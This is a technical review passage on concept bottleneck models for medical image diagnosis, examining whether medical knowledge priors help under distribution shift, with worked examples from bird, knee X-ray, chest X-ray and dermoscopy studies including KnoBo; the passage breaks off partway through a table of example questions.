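# Medical knowledge as a constraint on concept bottleneck models, and whether it helps when the data change

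## Concept bottleneck models, prior knowledge and distribution shift

A concept bottleneck model (CBM) is a machine-learning model that makes its prediction in two steps. It first scores an input, usually an image, for a list of named findings that a person could check, such as "irregular border" or "bone spur". It then computes the diagnosis or other label from those scores alone. The named findings are the concepts, and the layer of scores through which all information must pass is the bottleneck. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) gave the design its name and current form, although simpler systems for recognising faces and animals had used the idea by 2009. The literature has grown quickly since then, and *What's in the Bottle?* (Knab, Steinmann and colleagues, 2026) surveys more than 100 papers, over 80% of which deal only with images.

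Concept bottleneck models suit medicine because radiologists and dermatologists already describe images in a standard vocabulary of findings. These models might also reduce the problems caused by distribution shift, which is a difference between the data a model learned from and the data it meets in use. A network that goes straight from pixels to diagnosis can do very well on images like those it learned from and badly on images from another hospital, sometimes because it relies on a feature of the training images that has no bearing on disease. Researchers have tried to guard against such shifts with knowledge priors, which are constraints on the model drawn from experts, textbooks or research articles rather than from the labels of the training images.

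### The two stages

As a formula, the prediction is

$$\hat{y} = f(g(x)).$$

Here $x$ is the image, the concept predictor $g$ turns it into $k$ concept scores, and the label predictor $f$ turns those scores into a diagnosis. The concept predictor is normally a deep network. The label predictor is usually linear, so it scores each diagnosis as a weighted sum of the concept scores, and a doctor can read each weight as how much a finding counts for or against that diagnosis. In the knee X-ray experiment of Koh and colleagues, the $k = 10$ concepts were radiologists' ratings of findings such as bone spurs and narrowing of the joint space, and the label was a four-level grade of osteoarthritis. The bottleneck did not reduce accuracy in that experiment, with a root-mean-square error of 0.42 of a grade against 0.44 for an ordinary network.

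Developers can train the two parts together or in stages. Joint training minimises

$$L_Y\big(f(g(x)),\,y\big) + \lambda \sum_j L_{C_j}\big(g_j(x),\,c_j\big),$$

where $L_Y$ penalises wrong diagnoses, $L_{C_j}$ penalises wrong scores for concept $j$, and $\lambda$ sets the balance. As $\lambda$ goes to zero the concepts lose their hold and an ordinary network remains. In staged training the concept predictor learns first, from images with concept annotations. Developers then fit the label predictor to its scores ("sequential" training), or fit it separately to the true annotations ("independent" training). Joint training gives the concept scores a reason to drift towards whatever helps the diagnosis, and it is one source of leakage, that is, information in the scores beyond what the concepts mean.

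Any CBM assumes that, once the concepts are known, the image adds nothing about the label. Harmanani, Long and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-Language Models Encode Clinical Guidelines for Concept-Based Medical Reasoning*, object that this requires a complete and noise-free list of concepts, and a diagnosis that follows mechanically from which of them are present. Radiologists reading breast scans sometimes grade a lesion as worrying even though each feature looks benign on its own. The paper's system, MedCBR, therefore predicts both the concepts and the diagnosis from image features, and a language model then explains the result using a breast-imaging guideline. This means the diagnosis no longer passes through the bottleneck. MedCBR uses concepts and clinical knowledge, but it is not a CBM under the definition above, and limiting its concept list would not limit what its diagnosis can depend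 on.

### Where medical knowledge can enter

Dermatologists have been working with something close to a CBM for decades. To judge whether a mole is a melanoma they look at it through a dermoscope, a magnifier with a built-in light, and one of their scoring rules is the seven-point checklist. Mevorach, Farcomeni and colleagues (2025), in *A Comparison of Skin Lesions' Diagnoses*, give its terms. Three major criteria count two points each: an atypical pigment network, gray-blue areas and an atypical pattern of blood vessels. Four minor criteria count one point each: radial streaks, irregular blotches, irregular dots or globules, and signs of regression such as scar-like white areas. With $c_j = 1$ for a finding that is present and 0 for one that is absent, the total is

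$$s = 2(c_1 + c_2 + c_3) + (c_4 + c_5 + c_6 + c_7),$$

and a total of three or more suggests melanoma. A lesion with an atypical network and irregular dots reaches three. Take away the dots and it falls to two, below the threshold.

This sum is a label predictor that experts wrote by hand. A CBM built around it could use knowledge from the checklist at three points.

The list of concepts is a structure prior because it admits only these seven findings. It excludes the hospital's name, the patient's age and the ruler that some clinics lay beside a lesion, even if any of these would predict the label well in the training images.

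**The map from concepts to labels.** The weights of two and one are a parameter prior. A developer can fix the weights at these values, require only that each weight be positive, or use the values as a starting point that training can change. *Less Annotation, More Interpretation* (2026), a paper on cancer imaging, takes the third approach. It uses prior knowledge to set the initial weights of the label predictor and optionally adds a penalty during training.

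**Recognizing concepts.** The sum does not specify which pixels make a pigment network "atypical". Linking a concept's name to what is visible in an image is called grounding, and medical knowledge can help here too, because some clinical rules are close to measuring instructions. In the related ABCDE rule, as Mevorach and colleagues describe it, a border scores a point if the pigment network ends abruptly along at least a quarter of the lesion's circumference. *Less Annotation, More Interpretation* uses another kind of knowledge, how often a finding occurs in each disease, to train the concept predictor on patients without concept annotations.

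Grounding is the least settled of these. A medically sound list of concepts can still be of little use to an image model. Mevorach and colleagues write "gray-blue areas" and *Dermoscopy of Melanoma and Non-melanoma Skin Cancers* uses "blue-whitish veils" for what should be the same major criterion, and two annotators working from the two texts might well mark different lesions. Some documented findings can't be seen in a single photograph, such as itching and a change in size, which the Glasgow version of the checklist counts.

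### Four kinds of shift

Castro, Walker and Glocker (2019), in *Causality matters in medical imaging*, sort distribution shifts by the step at which the data change. For a skin lesion, the disease $Y$, which a biopsy confirms, causes the physical lesion $Z$, which in turn causes the image $X$. A shift can alter any link in that chain, or it can come from how the images were collected.

The same lesion can look different in an image when the equipment or staining changes. Dermoscopes vary in quality, magnification and lighting, and pathology laboratories stain tissue differently. Castro and colleagues call this acquisition shift, a change in $P(X \mid Z)$. *Causal Transfer in Medical Image Analysis* (2026) classifies differences between scanners as "covariate shift", where the images change but $P(Y \mid X)$, the probability of disease given the image, does not. That is somewhat optimistic,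 because if a colder lamp gives brown lesions a blue cast, the same blue pixels no longer indicate the same disease.

A confounder is a feature that correlates with the label in the training data but is not a valid basis for the diagnosis. Suppose one hospital supplied most of the melanomas and another most of the harmless moles. Anything that identifies the hospital, such as the tint of its lamp, then predicts the label. When the model is used on new data, this link may disappear (a *broken* confounder) or point the other way (a *reversed* confounder). Castro and colleagues show that when both the image and the diagnosis affect which cases enter a dataset, as in many curated benchmarks, the selection itself creates a false association, even if no one intends it. For example, if a collection includes every melanoma photograph but only the well-lit photographs of harmless moles, poor lighting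 predicts melanoma in that collection.

A disease can become more or less common while looking the same as before. In the ABCD scoring rule, dermatologists check a lesion for asymmetry along two perpendicular axes. *Incorporating Colour Information for Computer-Aided Diagnosis of Melanoma from Dermoscopy Images* reports that, in the data of Stolz and colleagues, 96% of melanomas were asymmetric on both axes, against 24% of benign lesions. This finding is four times as common in melanoma, so by Bayes' rule it multiplies the odds of melanoma by four. If half the lesions in the training set are melanomas, a lesion with this asymmetry has an 80% chance of being one. In a clinic where 5% of lesions are melanomas, the chance is about 17%.

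The relation between findings and disease can change when the disease itself looks different. *A Narrative Review of Current Knowledge on Cutaneous Melanoma* reports that the ABCD(E) criteria do not work for nodular melanomas, because these lack the irregular edges and mixed colours on which the criteria depend. Melanomas on palms and soles have their own pattern, with pigment in parallel ridges. A model fitted to the common, superficially spreading type would have the wrong weights for a clinic that saw mostly nodular melanomas. Labels can cause the same problem if two hospitals grade identical lesions by different standards.

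Moving from one hospital to another tends to combine these changes. *Robust and Efficient Medical Imaging with Self-Supervision* (2022) describes one comparison between images from several US clinics and images from Australia and New Zealand, in which the patients, the frequency of disease and the season all differed. The combination matters because different changes need different remedies. *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI* (2024) warns that a remedy that works for a change of equipment will fail when the frequency of disease has changed instead.

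### Why a knowledge prior should help

Koh and colleagues wrote that if the relation between concepts and label "remains invariant" under shift, one might hope that a CBM still performs well. Their argument needs two conditions. The first, *stable relation*, is that a given set of findings means the same for the diagnosis in the new setting as in the old. The second, *recognition*, is that the concept predictor still scores those findings correctly in the new setting. If both hold, and the concepts cover what matters for the diagnosis, the model can still use the concepts to get from the image to the correct label.

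A knowledge prior is supposed to make it more likely that the concepts keep a stable relation to the label and that the model still recognizes them when the data change. Findings that doctors have relied on in many hospitals are more likely to have a stable relation to the label than features that happened to separate the classes in one dataset. A parameter prior stops the label predictor from fitting its weights to accidental patterns in the training set. Concept recognition improves if the concept predictor learns from a broader or cleaner set of images than the task itself provides. The four shifts test these expectations to different degrees.

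| Shift | Stable relation | Recognition |
|---|---|---|
| Changed equipment or staining | Holds | At risk |
| Broken or reversed confounder | Holds if every concept is a valid finding | At risk if the concept predictor learned from confounded images |
| Changed disease frequency | Fails, but in a way that one constant can correct | Holds |
| Changed relation between findings and disease | Fails | May hold |

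The entry for disease frequency follows from Bayes' rule. With $\pi$ for the share of melanomas in the population,

$$\log \frac{P(y{=}1 \mid c)}{P(y{=}0 \mid c)} = \log \frac{P(c \mid y{=}1)}{P(c \mid y{=}0)} + \log \frac{\pi}{1-\pi}.$$

Only the last term depends on how common the disease is, so if only prevalence changes, the usual logistic label predictor needs a new intercept but can keep its weights. A prior on the sign or size of those weights neither causes nor corrects the error from the old intercept.

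Confounders are the harder case. Suppose again that one hospital supplied the melanomas and another the harmless moles. Atypical pigment networks will appear mostly in the first hospital's images, and a concept predictor trained on those images can score "atypical network" by the tint of the lamp. The diagnosis can then still depend on the hospital, even though the list contains no spurious concepts and the weight has the right sign. Checking concept accuracy on held-out images from the same collection will not expose this because, as Koh and colleagues note, a skewed validation set can reward a false cue just as the training set did. A prior on concepts and weights protects against a confounder only to the extent that the concepts' grounding in the images is free of it.

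A concept bottleneck does not by itself protect a model against distribution shift. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Concept-Based Unsupervised Domain Adaptation*, observe that CBMs typically assume training and test data come from the same distribution. Choi, Raghuram and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Concept Bottleneck for Foundation Models Under Distribution Shifts*, tested CBMs on data that break this assumption. They built CBMs on large pretrained image models in three ways, taking the concepts from a general-purpose bank, from a search for the concepts that gave the best accuracy, or from the language model GPT-3. On Waterbirds, where the task is to tell water birds from land birds and the background (water or land) changes between training and test, average accuracy over the two classes fell from about 98% to between 32% and 46%. A plain linear classifier on the same image features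 fell only to 54%. On Camelyon17, a set of tissue slides in which the hospital changes between training and test, the accuracy of the same three kinds of CBM changed by between +0.6 and −2.4 points.

Choi and colleagues then adapted the models to the new images without using their labels, and the results fit the two conditions fairly well. On noisy images and the hospital slides, most of the benefit came from realigning the concept scores, which repairs recognition. On the changed backgrounds, it came mostly from refitting the label predictor, with some help from extra concepts. Those CBMs had bottlenecks but no expert restriction on what might count as evidence, so the results show what a knowledge prior has to add, but not whether it succeeds. Koh and colleagues likewise did not expect an arbitrary set of concepts to make a model more robust.

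### How to read a reversed-confounder test

Researchers can test whether a model relies on a confounder by adding one to the training data and reversing it in the test data. Yang, Gandhi and colleagues (2024), in *A Textbook Remedy for Domain Shifts*, built ten such tests for KnoBo, a CBM whose concepts come from medical documents. Each test has two classes. In training, all the images of one class come from one group, such as one hospital, and all those of the other class come from a second group. The in-distribution (ID) test images keep this pairing, and the out-of-distribution (OOD) test images swap it. Both test sets have equal numbers of each class, so random guessing gives 50% accuracy.

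Three imaginary models fix the scale. One that follows only the confounder scores 100% ID and 0% OOD, because the rule that was always right is now always wrong. A guesser scores 50% on both. A model that uses only valid findings scores about the same on both, at whatever level those findings allow. Real models fall in between, and a rough reckoning helps to place them. Suppose a model follows the confounder on a share $a$ of the images, and on the rest uses valid findings with accuracy $v$. Then

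$$\text{ID} = a + (1-a)v, \qquad \text{OOD} = (1-a)v,$$

and the gap between the two scores is simply $a$.

One test took the X-rays for one lung finding from one public collection and those for the other finding from a second collection. A standard vision transformer, a common type of image network, scored 99.9% ID and 0.1% OOD, so it had learned to tell the collections apart and almost nothing else. When the confounder was the patient's age, KnoBo scored 88.8% ID and 38.8% OOD on chest X-rays. Its OOD score is a large improvement on the transformer's 3.2%, but it is still below the 50% that a model would get by guessing. Chance is not a plausible explanation, because with 500 test images the standard error is a little over two points. The confounder is still influencing KnoBo's answers, and by the calculation above it decides about half of them.

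A model can score above 50% OOD and still lose much of its accuracy when the data change. On skin lesions with age as the confounder, the same transformer scored 95.0% ID but only 61.3% OOD. KnoBo's scores of 84.0% and 79.7% on skin lesions confounded by sex rest on 300 images each, too few to distinguish a gap of four points from none. The ID figures may also be slightly too high, since Yang and colleagues measured them on the validation images they had used to choose the final version of each model.

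The average of the two scores approximates a model's accuracy when the confounder is unrelated to the class. In that case, both groups are equally common in both classes, so half the test images follow the old pairing and half follow the new one. A hospital would probably encounter something closer to this than to a complete reversal. However, the average does not distinguish a model that guesses at random from one that follows the confounder perfectly, because both get 50%.

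Age is also an awkward confounder because a disease may look different in patients of different ages. If the sick patients are mostly old in the training data but young in the test data, the relation between findings and disease may change too. That change can account for part of an ID–OOD gap, even in a model that doesn't use age.

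## The first tests: birds on new backgrounds and chest X-rays with planted confounders

Koh and colleagues built CBMs for two tasks, grading arthritis from knee X-rays and naming the species in bird photographs, but tested only the bird models under distribution shift. Three years later, another group planted confounders in chest X-ray data and used a language model to choose the concepts. Both groups found large gains from a bottleneck, but it is harder to tell how much of the gain came from the concepts themselves.

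### Who supplied the concepts

The knee concepts came from radiologists. The Osteoarthritis Initiative, a study of people with or at risk of knee arthritis, supplied 36,369 observations of single knees from 4,172 patients. Two radiologists graded the severity of each knee, and a third settled certain disagreements, but a single reader rated most of the other findings. Koh and colleagues started with 18 findings and dropped eight, including cysts, that were absent from at least 95% of the training images. The network had too few examples to learn these eight, and including them made its predicted grades worse. Radiologists use such findings to assign the grade, so the relation between concepts and label is about as stable as it could be.

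The bird data reflect less expertise. The collection holds 11,788 photographs of 200 species, with 312 yes-or-no attributes of the kind birdwatchers use, such as wing colour and beak shape. Crowd workers rather than bird experts labelled the attributes, and they disagreed on details such as whether a belly was red or reddish-brown. Koh and colleagues therefore took a majority vote within each species. If more than half the crow photographs were labelled as having black wings, every crow counted as black-winged. They then kept only the 112 attributes that at least ten species had. The resulting table of 200 species by 112 attributes is closer to a field guide than to a description of each photograph, and it ignores differences between males and females and between young and adult birds.

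| Model | Knee grade, root-mean-square error | Wrong species, original photographs | Wrong species, changed backgrounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard network | 0.441 | 17.5% | 62.7% |
| Joint CBM | 0.418 | 19.9% | 48.2% |
| Sequential CBM | 0.418 | 24.3% | 49.6% |
| Independent CBM | 0.435 | 24.0% | 48.2% |
| Multitask network | 0.425 | 16.2% | not tested |

A sequential CBM trained on about a quarter of the knee X-ray data matched the standard network trained on all of it. On the original bird photographs, the bottleneck lowered accuracy by two to seven points. The drop was smallest for the joint CBM, whose concept scores can drift towards the label.

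### Moving the birds

For the shift test, Koh and colleagues cut each bird out of its photograph and pasted it onto a different background. In the training set of the resulting dataset, TravelingBirds, each species had its own type of background. Black-billed cuckoos, for example, appeared on forest paths. The researchers shuffled these pairings in the test set, where the cuckoos appeared in coffee shops. A model that identified species by background would be wrong on almost every test image.

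The standard network misclassified 62.7% of the test birds. The three CBMs misclassified 48.2% to 49.6%, an improvement of 13 to 15 points that hardly depended on the training scheme. The CBMs' error was 24 to 28 points higher than on the original photographs, while the standard network's was 45 points higher. These increases only roughly measure the confounder's effect, because pasted birds differ from real photographs in other ways, and Koh and colleagues did not report errors on new birds shown on the backgrounds their species had in training.

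The CBMs failed at recognizing attributes, while the relation between attributes and species stayed intact. They got 3.1% to 3.4% of the attributes wrong on the original photographs, or fewer than four of the 112 per bird, and about 7% wrong on the changed backgrounds, or roughly eight per bird. The independent CBM's label predictor learned from the true attributes and had no access to the backgrounds, so the backgrounds must have affected its predictions entirely through the attribute scores.

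### Why shared attributes weaken the shortcut

Koh and colleagues explain the gain by the fact that many species share each attribute. Black wings occur on birds pasted onto forest paths, skies and many other scenes, so no one scene is a good sign of black wings. A short calculation shows how much this helps. Suppose all 200 species are equally common and $m$ of them have a given attribute. The correlation between that attribute and any one of the $m$ matching scenes is

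$$\phi = \sqrt{\frac{200-m}{199\,m}}.$$

For the species label, $m = 1$ and the correlation is 1, so the scene is a perfect cue. The correlation is only 0.31 for an attribute that ten species share, the fewest that Koh and colleagues allowed, and 0.14 for one that 40 share, so the wing is a far better cue than any one scene.

The shortcut still exists, however. In the training set, the scene determines the species, and the table then determines every attribute. A network that memorised the scenes of all black-winged species could predict "black wings" perfectly there without using any visual information from the bird. Attribute labels make this shortcut harder to learn, which is consistent with attribute errors doubling without the model collapsing.

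This protection depends on having many classes, but medical tests of confounding often have only two. Suppose one hospital supplies all the cases of one disease and a second hospital supplies all the cases of another, in equal numbers. A finding present in 80% of the first disease and 20% of the second then has a correlation of 0.6 with the hospital, with no other classes to dilute it.

The experiment also lacks a control, because Koh and colleagues did not run the multitask network in the table on TravelingBirds. That network learned to predict the attributes as a side task, without having to base its species prediction on them, and it made the fewest errors on the original photographs. The attribute labels might have improved the network's features even without a bottleneck, and we can't separate the effect of the labels from that of the bottleneck using the published numbers. Attribute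 labels also don't ensure that a model looks at the right part of the bird. *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (2021) found that learned concepts did not correspond to anything meaningful in the input image.

Koh and colleagues called this a toy experiment and said its result depended on the choice of concepts. *Hoeffding Concept Bottleneck Models with Applications to Overhead Images* (2026) supports that caution with a test on the two-class Waterbirds data. The concept list included descriptions of the background, and a linear CBM used them as a shortcut. Removing those descriptions and retraining the model with only the bird-related concepts raised performance on the worst groups by about 0.13. Retraining it with only the background concepts lowered performance by 0.08 to 0.11.

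### From labelled images to a list of phrases

Labeling 11,788 photographs with 312 attributes each takes about 3.7 million answers. Crowd workers can supply those for birds, but few hospitals could pay radiologists to do the same. Koh and colleagues named the need for concept annotations as a drawback of their design. Two kinds of model later removed most of that work. Vision-language models such as OpenAI's CLIP, which learn from pairs of images and texts, can score how well any phrase matches an image, and large language models can write the phrases. The label-free CBM combined the two, taking its concepts from GPT-3.

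Yan, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Robust and Interpretable Medical Image Classifiers via Concept Bottleneck Models*, applied this approach to chest X-rays. They asked GPT-4 which visual attributes help to recognise each disease, then had it shorten the answers and remove duplicates. For Covid-19, it listed peripheral ground-glass opacities, involvement of both lungs, spread over several lobes, and a "crazy-paving" pattern. The lists had 12 to 28 concepts, and a board-certified radiologist checked them.

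At least one of the concepts GPT-4 listed should have raised doubts. For effusion, which is fluid around the lung, it gave "layering fluid on lateral decubitus films". A lateral decubitus film is an X-ray of a patient lying on one side. The NIH collection used for most of the tests contains only frontal views, so the concept's score must have measured something other than what its name describes. The trained model still treated the concept as important evidence for effusion.

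To score the concepts, Yan and colleagues used BioViL, a vision-language model for medical images. BioViL turns an image into a grid of $H \times W$ feature vectors $V_{jk}$ and a phrase into a single vector $t_i$. The score of concept $i$ is the average similarity between the phrase and all the places on the grid:

$$s_i = \frac{1}{HW}\sum_{j,k}\frac{t_i^\top V_{jk}}{\lVert t_i\rVert\,\lVert V_{jk}\rVert}.$$

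After rescaling the scores to between 0 and 1, the researchers trained one linear layer to turn them into a diagnosis. They trained no other part of the model on the task's images. The knowledge prior here is a structure prior, which constrains the list of concepts but allows training to give each concept any weight for any disease.

### Four planted confounders

Three of the tests used the NIH collection. In the sex test, the model had to tell effusion from atelectasis, a partial collapse of the lung. All the training patients with atelectasis were male and all those with effusion were female, and the test set reversed this. In the age test, the normal training X-rays came from patients aged 16 or under and the abnormal ones from patients aged 70 or over, and the test set again reversed this. In a milder version, 10% of the training images in each class did not follow the age pattern.

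In the fourth test, models had to distinguish Covid-19 from other pneumonia. The Covid-19 images came from a mixture of public releases. The other pneumonia images came from a children's hospital in Guangzhou for training and from the NIH for testing. A model that had only learned to recognise the Guangzhou images would label every test image Covid-19, because none came from Guangzhou, and would score 50%, because the two classes were equally common. The floor is therefore 50%, compared with zero in the tests of sex and age.

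| Accuracy on the test set (%) | Sex | Age | Age, with 10% exceptions | Covid-19 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network trained end to end | 21.7 | 3.3 | 13.8 | 51.7 |
| BioViL image features, no concepts | 71.6 | 9.4 | 13.7 | 51.1 |
| The same features with dropout | 70.2 | 19.0 | 28.6 | 49.6 |
| Post-hoc CBM | 77.4 | 13.7 | 16.7 | 51.1 |
| Label-free CBM | 78.9 | 32.9 | 35.8 | 47.4 |
| CBM of Yan and colleagues | 79.6 | 50.7 | 53.4 | 62.4 |

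The bottleneck beat the plain BioViL features in all four tests, by an average of 25 points. The paper's headline figure of 19 points fits a comparison with the dropout version, in which training randomly blanks some of the features to prevent overfitting. Two established methods for resisting confounders, Fish and LISA, did about as badly as the ordinary network, even though using them requires knowing what the confounder is.

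On the age test, the best score in the table is a real gain on 9.4% but still no better than tossing a coin.

The post-hoc CBM adds a path around the bottleneck, a "residual" layer that corrects the concept-based prediction using other information from the image. With the same BioViL encoder, it scored only 13.7% on the age test, close to the score for the plain features. The added path is apparently enough to let the model rely on the confounder again.

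### How much the list of concepts contributed

In the sex test, most of the improvement came from BioViL's features rather than from concepts. Moving from a network trained end to end to those features raised accuracy from 21.7% to 71.6%, and the bottleneck added another eight points. In the age test, the features added six points and the bottleneck added 41.

Yan and colleagues also kept the GPT-4 concepts and changed the model that scored them. On the age test, accuracy fell from 50.7% with BioViL to 20.1% with MedCLIP, another medical vision-language model, and to 15.0% with the general-purpose CLIP. Accuracy also depended on how similarities were combined across the image. Replacing the average with a learned linear layer gave 27.0% on the age test, and a learned convolution gave 57.5%, although the convolution did much worse than the average on the sex test. All these versions had the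 same medical knowledge. *A Survey on Large Language Models for Critical Societal Domains* (2024) concluded that a useful CBM needs a strong vision-language model from its own field.

Changing the list of concepts while keeping BioViL had a smaller effect. With phrases written by radiologists, accuracy on the age test was 44.8%, six points lower than with GPT-4's list. This is weak evidence that GPT-4 knows more than radiologists, since Yan and colleagues drew the human phrases at random from an existing set to match the length of GPT-4's list. On the sex test, all the lists scored within a point of each other. Adding the negation of every GPT-4 concept brought in no new medical knowledge, but it lowered accuracy on the age test by more than nine points, to 41.3%. Part of the benefit must therefore depend on something other than medical content, such as the number of scores or the wording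 of the concepts.

Any short list of scores might help, because a short list leaves the linear layer less information about age to exploit. Yan and colleagues tested meaningless lists, but only on ordinary data. On a six-way diagnosis task, the model reached 63.3% with GPT-4's medical concepts and 56.0% when the researchers asked GPT-4 for random visual features of a photo instead. The medical content therefore added about seven points on that task. Measuring how much it added on the confounded tests would require running the same lists on them.

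The dropout results count against the simplest form of this explanation. Dropout also restricts what the classifier can use, but it gained only 10 to 15 points on the two age tests, while the concepts gained about 40. On the six-way task, dropout lost 20 points and the concepts lost almost none.

### The cost on ordinary images

Yang and colleagues, who developed KnoBo, write that this earlier approach "severely reduced in-domain performance", but they give no figure. Yan and colleagues tested their method on four datasets with no planted confounder, and the results depended heavily on which model scored the concepts. Each cell below gives the accuracy with plain image features, then the accuracy with concepts.

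| Image model | NIH, six diagnoses | Covid-QU | Pneumonia | Open-i |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BioViL | 63.7 → 63.3 | 78.1 → 78.0 | 86.7 → 88.5 | 71.0 → 72.8 |
| CLIP | 48.2 → 33.7 | 93.0 → 71.9 | 79.3 → 62.5 | 54.5 → 59.1 |
| MedCLIP | 48.6 → 44.4 | 89.0 → 64.8 | 81.7 → 46.3 | 52.6 → 57.9 |

With BioViL, the version that Yan and colleagues recommend, the bottleneck causes no severe loss. The two small gains are on test sets of 624 and 890 images, where differences of under two points mean little. With CLIP and MedCLIP, the bottleneck lost up to 35 points. Comparisons within BioViL also leave out the simple classifier on CLIP's features, which reached 93.0% on Covid-QU. A hospital that chose the BioViL bottleneck for its robustness would therefore give up 15 points on similar data.

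Yang and colleagues may have been thinking of the confounded datasets, where any model that ignores the confounder must lose some in-distribution accuracy. Yan and colleagues show this accuracy only as training curves for the two age tests, and the accuracy axis for the main age test starts at 70%. If the CBM scored at least 70% in distribution and 50.7% on the reversed test, then by the calculation in the previous section, age still decided about a fifth or more of its answers. The criticism is plausible for those datasets but wrong for the BioViL model on ordinary X-rays.

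### Checking the concepts as well as the diagnosis

Koh and colleagues had attribute labels for their test birds, so they could see that attribute errors doubled when the backgrounds changed. Yan and colleagues had no concept labels and could check only the final diagnosis. A radiologist reviewed the model's explanations for ten pneumonia X-rays and mostly agreed with them, but the model had classified all ten correctly. Yan and colleagues traced most of the model's mistakes on the same dataset to wrong concept scores. In one case, the model gave a normal X-ray a high score for "presence of alveolar consolidation".

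Scoring a language model's list of concepts with BioViL has one advantage over learning concepts from labels on the training images. The bird CBMs learned to recognise attributes from the same photographs that carried the confounder. BioViL had been trained before anyone planted a confounder, so the pairing of age and disease in the training set could not change how it scored a concept. But its scores could still vary with age for other reasons. If BioViL tends to give older lungs a lower score for "clear lung fields", even when they are healthy, the linear layer can use that score as a measure of age, and the weight it learns will look medically sensible.

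Later work has also moved away from concept lists written in advance. In 2026, MIT News described a method that extracts concepts from a model already trained on the task and puts them into plain language. This avoids concepts that are irrelevant to the task or too coarse for it. It also loses the protection an outside list is supposed to provide, because a model trained on confounded X-rays may well have learned the patient's age as a concept.

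## KnoBo: building a bottleneck from medical documents

For KnoBo, short for Knowledge-enhanced Bottlenecks, Yang and colleagues had GPT-4 write concepts from passages in medical documents, then trained a separate classifier to recognise each one. Yan and colleagues had instead asked GPT-4 for concepts without giving it any documents, and scored each concept by the similarity between its phrase and the image. Yang and colleagues compare their approach to medical education, where students learn from textbooks first and from patients later. In *Training Medical AI with Knowledge, Not Shortcuts*, an article from the GRASP Lab at the team's university, co-author Mark Yatskar contrasts the approach with the usual practice of giving a system a lot of data and leaving it to work out the rest.

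### Untrained networks against raw pixels

The argument for adding medical knowledge starts from an experiment on untrained networks. A network's design favours some patterns over others even before training. Saxe, Koh and colleagues explained in *On Random Weights and Unsupervised Feature Learning* why some networks with random weights produce useful features for recognising objects. Whatever their weights, certain designs respond to particular spatial frequencies and give similar output when an object moves within the frame. Ulyanov, Vedaldi and Lempitsky (2017) used an untrained network to remove noise from images and fill in missing parts in *Deep Image Prior*. This built-in preference is named after that paper.

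Yang and colleagues looked for such a prior in medical images. They took a vision transformer (ViT-L/14) and a convolutional network (ConvNext-L), both with random, frozen weights. Each network turned an image into 768 numbers, from which a linear classifier learned to predict the label. For comparison, they trained the same kind of classifier on raw pixels, using the first 768 of the 784 values in a 28-by-28 grey thumbnail of each image. The table gives average accuracy (%) over five datasets of each kind.

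| Input to the linear classifier | Natural images | X-rays | Skin lesions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (random guessing) | 6.4 | 27.8 | 37.9 |
| Raw pixels | 16.0 | 53.2 | 61.6 |
| Untrained ConvNext-L | 20.5 | 47.6 | 55.8 |
| Untrained ViT-L/14 | 30.7 | 50.6 | 61.5 |

On natural images, the transformer's features were nearly twice as accurate as pixels, but they had no advantage on medical images. Yang and colleagues concluded in their conference slides that "deep models don't have good priors for the medical domain."

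The results on individual datasets support that claim less strongly. Most of the X-ray gap comes from one dataset, Pneumonia, where the pixel classifier scored 77.6% and the transformer 67.6%. On the other four, the pixel classifier averaged 47.1% and the transformer 46.4%. The tie on skin lesions depends on a dataset with only 20 test images, of which the pixel classifier got 14 right and the transformer ten. Without that dataset, the transformer leads by 63.0% to 59.5%. The transformer's printed skin average of 61.5% also looks like an error, since its five results average 60.4%. The claim is better supported for the convolutional network, which did worse than the pixel classifier on eight of the ten medical datasets.

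An advantage of almost 15 points on natural images shrinks to very little on medical ones. One plausible reason is that radiographers position patients in a standard way, so a given pixel shows roughly the same part of the chest in every X-ray, and tolerance for objects that move around the frame helps less.

The experiment gives much less support to the paper's conclusion that this missing prior is a main cause of failure under distribution shift, because the data were split at random, with no shift between training and test sets. Raw pixels also did best on X-rays, and there is little reason to expect a classifier on raw pixels to resist a confounder. Network designs do contain some prior that suits medical images. *Theoretical Perspectives on Deep Learning Methods in Inverse Problems* (2022) reports that untrained networks can improve image quality in accelerated MRI, where software reconstructs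 a scan from fewer measurements than usual. But a prior that helps to reconstruct an image may not help to diagnose from it.

KnoBo's X-ray encoder started as OpenCLIP, an open version of CLIP pretrained on web images and captions, and Yang and colleagues trained it further on chest X-rays. A linear classifier on the resulting features averages 73.8% on the five X-ray datasets, against 50.6% for the untrained transformer. Pretraining therefore makes the features much more useful than the architecture alone does, at least for images like those in the training set.

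### Three factors

Yang and colleagues describe KnoBo as a probability model. For an image $I$ with label $y$, a list of concepts $C$ and label-predictor weights $\theta$,

$$\log P(y, C, \theta \mid I) = \log P(C) + \log P(\theta) + \log P(y \mid I, C, \theta).$$

The first term is the structure prior, which favours concept lists that agree with the medical documents. The second is the parameter prior, which favours weights that agree with medical knowledge about each finding. The third, which Yang and colleagues call the bottleneck predictor, measures how well a CBM with that list and those weights predicts the training labels.

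The formula organises the method, but the researchers do not maximise it as a whole, because a joint search over concept lists and weights is intractable. Instead, they fix the list first and then train the weights. They also never compute $P(C)$, and treat a list as probable because a language model produced it after reading the documents. The formula treats the list and the weights as independent, but each weight belongs to one pair of concept and class, so the prior on the weights cannot be defined until the list is fixed.

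In KnoBo, as in the CBM of Yan and colleagues, only the final linear layer is trained on the diagnostic task's images. If researchers plant a confounder in those images, it can affect KnoBo only through that layer's weights.

### From documents to questions

The main version of KnoBo draws on PubMed, the US National Library of Medicine's database of medical research. Yang and colleagues downloaded 5.5 million articles, in full rather than as abstracts, and cut them into 156.9 million snippets. Other versions use Wikipedia, 18 medical textbooks, or about 9,300 documents from StatPearls, an online resource for medical practitioners. The procedure is the same for each source:

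1. The names of the diseases serve as the first search queries.
2. For each query, a ranking formula called BM25 retrieves the ten best-matching documents. It scores a text by the query words it contains and gives rare words more weight.
3. GPT-4 turns the useful information in those documents into yes-or-no questions. With each question it gives the document's number and a supporting sentence.
4. The new questions join the concept list, if they pass the filters described below, and serve as the next queries. The loop continues until the list is long enough.

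The prompt tells GPT-4 to answer as an experienced radiologist or dermatologist. Each question has to concern something visible in the image alone, be general enough to reuse, and leave out the name of the disease. If the documents contain nothing useful, GPT-4 can skip them. Yang and colleagues give these examples:

| Query | What the retrieved passage reports | Resulting question |
|---|---|---|
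| Covid-19 | H1N1 influenza most often shows ground-glass opacities and markings around the airways | Is there ground-glass opacity? |
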